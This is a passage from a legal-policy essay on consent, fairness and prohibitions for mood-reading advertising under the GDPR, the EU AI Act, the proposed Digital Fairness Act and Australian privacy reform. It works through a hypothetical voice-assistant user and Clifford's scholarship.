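The EU's data protection regulators had rejected a similar idea in 2017, saying that a company could not defend take-it-or-leave-it consent by pointing to its competitors. Otherwise, the validity of a person's consent would depend on what other companies did and on whether that person thought their services equivalent, and the company would have to monitor the market constantly.

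Clifford and colleagues saw merit in these points but doubted that such a strict line would last. They preferred a graduated approach. If a company dominated its market, regulators would presume that consent was not free, and the company could try to prove otherwise. A minor company might be allowed to make its service conditional on consent, because people could go elsewhere. But consent would not automatically count as free just because a company was not dominant. Three companies with 30% of the market each would not normally count as dominant, but they might all have similar privacy policies.

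The Court partly adopted this approach in *Meta Platforms*, which began when Germany's competition authority ordered Facebook in 2019 to stop combining data from different sources without voluntary consent. The Court held that dominance does not in itself make consent invalid but is an important factor. It also held that users must be able to refuse processing that the service does not need and still use the service. The company may have to offer them an equivalent version, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

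Meta responded in November 2023 by asking Europeans either to consent to personalised advertising or to pay for a subscription. Clifford and colleagues had already asked whether such an arrangement would put a price on fundamental rights. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board said that large platforms would usually not obtain valid consent if they offered only these two options. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, which sets special duties for the largest platforms. Meta then committed to offering a version with less personalised advertising from January 2026. Regulators have therefore become stricter with the largest companies, as the graduated approach would suggest.

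The case for being more lenient with small companies is weaker. Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that a small company's breach can harm a person as much as a large one's. Nora's position once she has bought the device also depends little on the manufacturer's market share. Even a tiny manufacturer could add the mood clause in a software update a year later, and she would have to accept it or throw the assistant away. Clifford and colleagues themselves predicted that the "freely given" condition might matter most when companies update existing terms.

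### Fairness after valid consent

Suppose the company now does all this properly. Nora can refuse mood-based advertising and keep using the assistant, but she ticks the box to accept it. Article 5(1)(a) of the GDPR still requires the company to process her data "fairly", as well as lawfully and transparently.

Clifford and Ausloos (2018), in *Data protection and the role of fairness*, argue that fairness is distinct from the other principles and has an overarching role in the GDPR. They divide it into two elements:

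- **Procedural fairness** concerns how a company treats people. It includes being transparent, responding in good time and taking care that people can understand and use their rights.
- **Fair balancing** concerns whether the company has given proper weight to people's interests. It includes the tests of necessity and proportionality.

Both elements apply before processing starts (ex ante) and after it starts (ex post). Nora's company must choose a suitable legal ground and explain what it plans to do before it records anything. Once recording starts, it must let her see her data, have it erased and withdraw her consent.

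The ex ante safeguards can miss people entirely. *What does ‘fairness’ mean in (data protection) law?*, a tutorial at the computing conference FAT* 2020, illustrates this with visitors to Nora, the user of an imaginary voice assistant. Her guests never saw the set-up screen, and if she asks for a copy of her recordings, she may also receive theirs.

For Clifford and Ausloos, fairness partly overlaps with the other principles. Transparency is part of procedural fairness, and the legal grounds are examples of fair balancing. It is reasonable to ask what else fairness requires of a company that has met the transparency requirements and has a legal ground.

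After a year, the system has learned that Nora spends most when she is upset and alone late at night, and it times its advertisements accordingly. The company is still using her mood to choose advertisements, as she agreed, but she could hardly have foreseen that it would come to earn the most from her on the nights she feels worst. Fair balancing requires the company to consider whether this use is proportionate, given how it affects her.

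The company could reply that she consented and can withdraw. A strict judge might reach the same result without relying on fairness, by holding that her consent was never properly informed. Fairness therefore adds most when the harmful effect emerges only after consent, or when the company relies on a legal ground that does not require agreement.

Häuselmann and Custers (2024), in *Substantive fairness in the GDPR*, argue that a company could follow every procedural rule and still produce an unfair outcome. Their examples include food deliveries that cost up to 50% more in wealthy neighbourhoods and umbrellas that cost more when it rains. The umbrella example is poor because a shop can raise prices when it rains without processing anyone's data. A better example would be an umbrella seller who charged more to customers whose voices sounded anxious.

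### Is fairness too vague to apply?

Maynard and Harrington, of the law firm Covington, observe in *It's just not fair! The ambiguity of GDPR fairness principle* that the GDPR contains very little guidance on when processing is fair. This matters because a company that breaches the fairness principle can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, and companies should be able to tell in advance what will get them fined.

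One solution is to interpret fairness narrowly. The legal scholar Sarah Eskens, and separately Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, have treated it as little more than transparency. Häuselmann and Custers reply that a company can be completely open about using a discriminatory system. They add that lawmakers would not have listed lawfulness, fairness and transparency separately if they had meant only two principles.

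Häuselmann and Custers, who call Clifford and Ausloos's article a "landmark paper", try to make the fairness principle more definite by drawing on other areas of law. They take good faith, the absence of detrimental effects and respect for autonomy from consumer law, and the rule against abusing a dominant position from competition law. They add non-discrimination, attention to people's vulnerabilities and accuracy. They also suggest looking for unfairness instead of trying to define fairness, because people find it easier to agree that an outcome is unfair.

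This list would help a regulator examine Nora's case, which involves at least autonomy, vulnerability and detrimental effects. It does not specify how much weight each factor should get, so companies would still have to learn a good deal from decisions in individual cases.

Regulators have begun to set out how to assess fairness. In disputes over Facebook and Instagram in 2022, the European Data Protection Board held that fairness has an independent meaning. It considered users' reasonable expectations, the harm the processing might cause them and the imbalance of power between the parties.

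The Board applied the principle to TikTok in 2023. When children signed up, a pop-up nudged them towards a public account by offering a "Skip" button on the right. When they posted a video, "Post Now" appeared in bold, dark text beside a paler button to cancel. The Board found both designs unfair, and the Irish regulator fined TikTok €345 million for these and other breaches. In 2024 the regulator fined LinkedIn €310 million over targeted advertising, finding that the company lacked a valid legal ground and had acted unfairly.

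The TikTok decision is the best answer to the objection that fairness is too vague, because the finding of unfairness did not depend on a missing legal ground and any designer can see what was wrong with the buttons. But the decision was about children and how a company presented a choice, which is mostly a procedural matter. It gives less guidance on Nora's late-night advertisements, because she is an adult who made a clear choice and the unfairness is in what happened afterwards.

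### Clifford's defence of control

The GDPR's consent rules and data rights both serve the idea that people "should have control of their own personal data", which *Individual Control and the GDPR* traces to Recital 7. Many scholars doubt that people can have this control, and Clifford accepts much of their criticism in his 2024 book, *Data Protection Law and Emotion*. According to LSE's summary, this includes the concerns that people lack the capacity to act in their own best interests and that their decisions about data harm others. He also recognises that the law relies on companies with little interest in complying to treat people fairly, and that its vagueness gives these companies a lot of latitude.

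He nevertheless defends control in two ways. First, he argues that it is often harder than critics suggest to tell whether data protection laws work. In the chapter *The Limits of Data Protection Law* (2024), he distinguishes the law's limitations as a regulatory instrument from its limits as one framework among many. A critic who complains that the GDPR has not ended manipulative advertising may be blaming it for a problem that is partly the responsibility of consumer law. Clifford says that we need to understand the values behind the law, which may differ between countries, to judge whether it is effective.

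Another practical reason for caution, which applies to any law meant to deter, is that the products companies decided not to launch are hard to count. If Nora's manufacturer had dropped mood-based advertising on its lawyers' advice, she would never have known.

Clifford's second argument is that control has a "conceptual value" distinct from its usefulness as a tool. By analogy, most patients follow their doctor's advice, and some who refuse it choose badly, but few people would conclude that doctors should stop asking for consent. The right to refuse recognises that the decision belongs to the patient. In October 2024 Clifford discussed the book in Amsterdam with the scholars Silvia de Conca and Marijn Sax. According to IViR's announcement of the event, *Book talk*, he uses research on law and emotion to clarify both the practical difficulties of control and its conceptual value.

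Sceptics can reply to the first argument that the same uncertainty prevents anyone from showing that the law has worked, and meanwhile people spend a great deal of time on consent requests. Their reply to the second is stronger. The American legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog argues that control over data is often illusory and that offering more of it can overwhelm people. On this view, consent also helps companies, because each click shifts responsibility to the user and makes an industry-wide problem look like a series of personal choices, so a mostly symbolic right could be worse than none.

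This is a serious objection to treating consent as sufficient. It is less persuasive against the power to refuse, withdraw consent or have data erased, because that power doesn't burden Nora if she never uses it. Clifford can keep that power and still hold the company to its duty of fairness after she agrees. He has more difficulty with the harm that one person's choice does to others. Nora's control over her own data doesn't protect a guest whose voice the assistant analyses over dinner. To protect the guest, the law would need a rule that binds the company whatever Nora has agreed to.

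## Prohibiting uses of emotional AI, and reform in Australia

An outright ban would protect Nora's dinner guest as well as Nora. In 2019 Clifford argued that the EU might need to prohibit some commercial uses of emotion detection, and could do so through consumer law without rewriting the GDPR. He later co-wrote articles in Australia that raise similar doubts about consent under that country's weaker privacy law.

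### How a blacklist entry would work

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires controllers to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". Clifford separates this requirement from the question of whether the controller has a legal ground, such as consent. The legal ground matters only if the purpose is legitimate. If another law forbids the purpose, there is no need to assess the processing under the GDPR. He gives the example of a hacker, whom prosecutors can charge under criminal law without asking what legal ground he had for processing his victims' data.

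Clifford suggests that the EU forbid specific consumer uses of emotion detection by adding them to the blacklist in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. He does not draft an entry, but one might read "using a consumer's detected emotional state to choose or time an advertisement". The manufacturer in Nora's case could not then defend its late-night advertisements by showing that she had consented, and no regulator would have to weigh the company's interests against hers.

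Clifford turns to consumer law because of *Breyer*, the case about IP addresses. The Court also held there that a country cannot decide in advance, for a whole category of data, the outcome of balancing a company's interests against a person's rights. Clifford argues that banning the purpose leaves nothing to balance. If a single country imposed such a ban, a court might still treat it as deciding the balance in advance, but EU legislators wrote the GDPR and can add to it.

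Clifford cites Cayla, an internet-connected doll that Germany's telecoms regulator banned in 2017, as a warning. The regulator relied on a national law against hidden recording devices, and shops in several other EU countries kept selling the doll. The ban also covered only the product and not the practice behind it, so the regulator had to act again when children's smartwatches let parents listen in. A blacklist entry would cover the practice throughout the EU.

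Clifford leaves the question of which uses to ban to research with philosophers and social scientists, though he gives some hints. He would not let Facebook target vulnerable teenagers, or let companies use "super cookies" designed to be permanent. He also points out that EU law forbids television advertising for prescription medicines, and asks whether it is fair to target an emotional state that reveals the condition such a medicine treats.

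For a general test of what to prohibit, Clifford looks to the legal scholar Robert Baldwin, who ranks nudges by how much reflection they leave people. Some help a person think, some exploit a bias, and the most severe block reflection altogether. Clifford concedes that the difference between exploiting a bias and blocking reflection may be one of degree, which makes it hard to draw the clear line a blacklist needs. His own definition of manipulation would not help, because it probably excludes most mood-based advertising. A ban broad enough to cover such advertising would need another basis, such as the cumulative effect on society.

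### Obstacles in EU law

Only the EU legislator can amend the blacklist, and member states cannot add their own entries because the directive sets the maximum as well as the minimum level of protection. In 2009 the Court rejected Belgium's general ban on selling products in bundles, a practice not on the list. A government that wanted to act alone would need a reason other than consumer protection. Germany relied on human dignity in *Omega* (2004), when the Court let it prohibit a laser game that simulated killing, but that argument would be hard to apply to an advertisement for scented candles.

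The average consumer standard may also apply to blacklisted practices. These are supposedly unfair "in all circumstances", but Clifford cites scholars who have noticed that the Court still examines the circumstances. *Purely Creative* (2012) concerned letters telling people they had won prizes that they then had to pay to claim. The Court told judges to consider whether the people targeted could understand the information they received. A company might therefore escape the blacklist with a clear enough notice and still breach the GDPR.

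The hardest part of making a blacklist is drafting its entries. Clifford considers an entry for cookies that reappear after the user deletes them, but doubts it would achieve much, because such cookies already break data protection and electronic privacy law. A vaguer entry would cover more practices, but it would bring back the case-by-case assessment the blacklist is meant to avoid.

This dilemma seems milder for emotion detection than Clifford suggests. A drafter can describe what the company does (infers a mood, then picks an advertisement) and leave out the effect on the customer, which is the hard part to prove. But a prohibition drafted this way can be too broad. The entry above would stop a music service from promoting a cheerful album to a listener who had asked it to respond to her mood. An exception for people who ask would solve that, but it would also make the prohibition depend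 on consent again.

Clifford had reason to doubt that legislators wanted bans. When the EU revised its consumer rules in 2019, it required sellers to tell customers if an automated system had personalised a price. Clifford accepts that some price differences are good for consumers, and student discounts are uncontroversial. But he argues that the EU should have blacklisted at least some forms of personalised pricing. In his view, the duty to inform legitimised the practice and gave legal certainty to industry instead of consumers.

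### What the AI Act bans

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act of 2024 prohibits systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not extend to shops. It has applied since 2 February 2025, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* records, and the European Commission approved non-binding guidelines two days later. The Commission reads the exceptions narrowly, so an employer cannot justify general monitoring of stress by calling it a safety measure. A system that warns tired drivers is outside the ban, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion.

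The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* emphasises that the Act leaves other emotion recognition legal. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a call centre, which may not analyse its employees' voices for anger but may run the same software on its customers.

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. Unlike the GDPR, the Act does not require biometric data to identify anyone, so measurements of a face, a voice or a typing rhythm can qualify. The data must still be personal, which may exclude a billboard that infers the emotions of an anonymous crowd. The workplace ban does not itself mention biometric data, but the Commission interprets it as covering only systems that use such data.

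EPIC's *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition Under EU AI Act* point out that a guess about emotion could be based on "any form of information". One example is the words people type, which are not biometric data.

| System | Emotion recognition under the Act? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Call centre software that tracks employees' moods from their voices | Yes | Illegal, apart from medical and safety uses |
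| The same software, used on customers | Yes | Legal, with high-risk duties and a duty to inform |
| Nora's assistant, choosing advertisements from her tone of voice | Yes | Legal, with high-risk duties and a duty to inform |
| A shopping chatbot that infers from Nora's typed words that she is low | No | No duties specific to emotion recognition |

The high-risk duties fall mainly on the maker, who must manage risks, document the system, test its accuracy and allow for human oversight. The duty to inform falls on whoever uses the system. Under the Act, both were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties for such systems, to December 2027 at the latest.

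The difference between the last two rows of the table is hard to defend. The assistant and the chatbot may reach the same conclusion about Nora and show her the same advertisement, yet only the assistant's operator has to tell her that it is reading her mood. The chatbot's provider has to make sure she knows she is talking to a machine.

A separate ban in Article 5(1)(a) covers AI of any kind, including the chatbot. It prohibits subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The techniques must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Clifford's definition requires that a choice be disabled, not just impaired, but it does not require significant harm. A few candles bought on bad evenings would hardly meet that requirement,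 while a gambling app that timed its offers to a player's despair would be much more likely to qualify. The Act's recitals add that ordinary advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation if it complies with the law. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits the exploitation of vulnerabilities, but only those that come from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, which do not include grief.

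The case for protecting employees but not customers depends on the use. The recitals justify the workplace ban by the weak science behind emotion recognition and the imbalance of power at work and school. The science is no better in a shop, but the imbalance is different because a shopper can usually walk out, and a false reading may lead to nothing worse than an irrelevant advertisement. That is a fair reason to leave billboards out of the ban, but a weaker reason to leave out a device that listens in someone's kitchen.

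### A ban that does not depend on biometrics

In *A Right of Social Dialogue on Automated Decision-Making* (2023), Clifford, Goldenfein and colleagues commented briefly that the draft AI Act left "a clear space" for rules in particular sectors that face the citizen-consumer, because it focused on the companies that develop and deploy AI. The final Act keeps that space open, since its recitals state that classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under other laws.

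Their article is mainly about Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Even where a contract or explicit consent allows such decisions, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. The authors wanted to develop this into a right of "social dialogue", a term from labour law for consultation between management and workers. Drivers for Uber and Ola had already invoked Article 22 in court with some success. The authors saw it as a right that groups could use with help from unions, and eventually as a right for everybody.

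It would do little for Nora in its current form. European regulators have advised that targeted advertising usually doesn't have a significant enough effect, but that it may when a company uses what it knows about a person's vulnerabilities.

The same article discusses a proposed directive on platform work, such as food delivery and ride hailing. The EU adopted the directive in 2024, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. It prohibits platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process personal data on a worker's "emotional or psychological state". The ban is not limited to biometric data, so a delivery company may not infer a courier's mood from his messages or his face. This is good evidence that legislators can write a short, workable ban on emotional data, but it does not prove that they would do so for customers, whose position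 is less precarious.

### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a regulation to replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. In the explanatory memorandum to its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission concedes that the old framework was "conceived in a market that pre-dated the data and attention economy". Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions.

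The proposal would loosen one of the constraints that Clifford identified. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission could add deceptive interface designs to the blacklist by delegated act, without waiting for new legislation. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reported ten such designs two days before the proposal's publication. But the power covers interface design, and the problem with Nora's advertisements is their timing, so the Commission might struggle to use it against them.

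Mood-based advertising would fall more naturally under Article 12, which prohibits advertising based on profiling if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor, or if the trader uses special category data. Whether the prohibition covers mood-based advertising to adults therefore depends on whether a mood reading counts as health data, which the Court has not decided. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 12 does not include it. The wider ban was closer to Clifford's proposal than any other option the Commission considered.

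Two other changes would help somewhat. The vulnerability test would cover a "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", which could describe Nora's bereavement, though not an ordinary bad evening. Article 13 would also prohibit some personalised pricing that is likely to harm minors or vulnerable people, which goes beyond the duty to inform that Clifford criticised. Traders would not have to collect extra data to find out who is vulnerable, which is sensible because otherwise a rule against exploiting sad customers would require every shop to identify them. A company that already reads moods is in a different position because its own system may have labelled the customer as distressed, but it could still argue that a 70% probability of sadness is not reasonable certainty.

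Campaigners had asked for more than the Commission proposed. In *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi called for a presumption that addictive design is unfair when it uses emotional profiling. DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) called for a longer blacklist covering manipulative and addictive design. After the proposal was published, EDRi's adviser Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomed its new prohibitions but objected that it would still leave too much of the work to users. The German journalist Meineck (2026) was harsher in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist* ("Schluffi" roughly means slouch). He thinks the Commission treated several subjects too gently, including personalised advertising. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer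 Protection*, by Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), found significant advances but also provisions that need clarifying. Anne-Lise Sibony had written with Clifford on unlawful personalisation in 2020.

Others object that Europe already has enough rules. The law firm Goodwin (2025) reported sceptics' view that the new act risked duplicating existing law, and Freshfields' *The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act* (2026) warned of further complexity for online platforms. Nora's manufacturer already has to consider the GDPR, consumer law and the AI Act. A specific ban would at least make it clear that a particular practice is illegal, which another general duty would not.

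A better argument against a ban is that nobody has shown that advertising timed to a detected mood works better than other advertising. EU law also protects the freedom to conduct a business, so Clifford accepts that any restriction has to be proportionate. His side can reply that sellers lose little by giving up a technique that doesn't work. This reply is persuasive for covert mood reading, but less so when customers want a service to respond to how they feel.

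### Consent and children in Australia

In 2019 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) recommended stricter consent rules in the Privacy Act and stronger consumer law. In *Consumer Privacy and Consent* (2020), Clifford and Paterson considered such reforms timely. They argued that reformers should draw on the long debate in contract and consumer law about how far consent benefits people and which other protections it needs. This is close to Clifford's position on European law, but Australian law gave him fewer protections to build on. The Privacy Act has long exempted most small businesses, so it might not cover a small manufacturer of voice assistants.

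The case against relying on consent is easiest to make for children. In *Adtech and Children's Data Rights*, Archbold, Clifford and colleagues (2021) proposed that companies should not profile children for advertising unless they can show that it is in the children's best interests. The ACCC had recommended asking a child's guardian for consent. Archbold and colleagues replied that parents struggle to make such decisions even about their own data, and that letting parents decide is hard to reconcile with the autonomy of a teenager who is able to decide. Where the law does use parental consent, they want companies to make reasonable efforts to check that the child's views received due weight.

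Archbold and colleagues chose between two existing models. Britain's data protection regulator told online services to switch profiling off by default unless they had a compelling reason not to. Ireland's regulator proposed in a 2020 draft that companies should not profile children for marketing unless they could prove that it served the children's interests, and made clear that merely showing them things they might like would not qualify. Archbold and colleagues preferred the Irish approach. Following the legal scholar Eva Lievens, they borrowed the precautionary principle from environmental policy, which holds that lawmakers should not wait for certainty if there are scientific indications of danger.

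The authors answer the possible objection that this is paternalistic by saying that the United Nations committee whose recommendation they follow had consulted more than 700 children, so the ban partly reflects what children asked for. A practical problem is that a company has to identify children in order to leave them alone, which may mean collecting more data about everyone. The argument also doesn't carry over easily to adults, because it relies on the fact that children's identities and judgement are still developing.

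### What Australia has enacted

The ACCC's report led to a review of the Privacy Act, which the Attorney-General's Department continued in its *Privacy Act Review Discussion Paper* (2021). The review's most important recommendation for emotional AI was a "fair and reasonable" test. A company's handling of personal information would have to be fair and reasonable in the circumstances, even if the person had consented. The test resembles the part of the GDPR's fairness principle that could still protect Nora after she ticks the box. The government agreed to the test in principle in 2023 but left it out of the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024.

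The 2024 Act did let people sue over serious invasions of privacy from June 2025. That right suits secret recording in a home better than an advertisement that someone agreed to receive. The Act also requires the privacy regulator to register a Children's Online Privacy Code by 10 December 2026. Reset.Tech Australia, a campaign group, expected the code to deal with targeted advertising. In its submission on the code, Queensland University of Technology cited the article by Archbold, Clifford and their colleagues, and called it "imperative" that the remaining privacy reforms pass.

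From the same date, companies must explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions that could significantly affect people. This falls well short of social dialogue, because the duty lets people find out that a computer makes the decision but does not entitle them to have a human reconsider it.

Consumer law has a similar gap. The privacy regulator, the OAIC, has pointed out that the Australian Consumer Law prohibits misleading conduct, unconscionable conduct and unfair contract terms but does not focus on personal information. Nora's advertisements may be truthful, and courts are reluctant to find conduct unconscionable. The consumer research centre CPRC therefore argued that a general ban on unfair trading would still be needed alongside a fair and reasonable test for data, because unfair practices extend beyond privacy.

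In October 2024 the government promised such a ban. The version the Treasury consulted on the following month would prohibit conduct that unreasonably distorts or manipulates a consumer's economic decisions and causes material detriment. Unlike the AI Act's definition, it would treat Nora's voice and her typed messages alike. But a court would have to decide what is unreasonable, and Nora would have to show that the advertisements had caused her material detriment.

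The government has been less keen on laws specific to AI. In September 2024 it proposed mandatory "guardrails", such as testing and human oversight, for high-risk uses, but in its National AI Plan of December 2025 it chose to build on existing laws and regulators instead. There is a reasonable case for this, since general laws apply to new technology without amendment, and the EU's trouble with typed text shows how quickly a technical definition can become outdated. But the case depends on how good the general laws are, and the 2024 privacy amendments left out the test that would have most helped people who had already consented.
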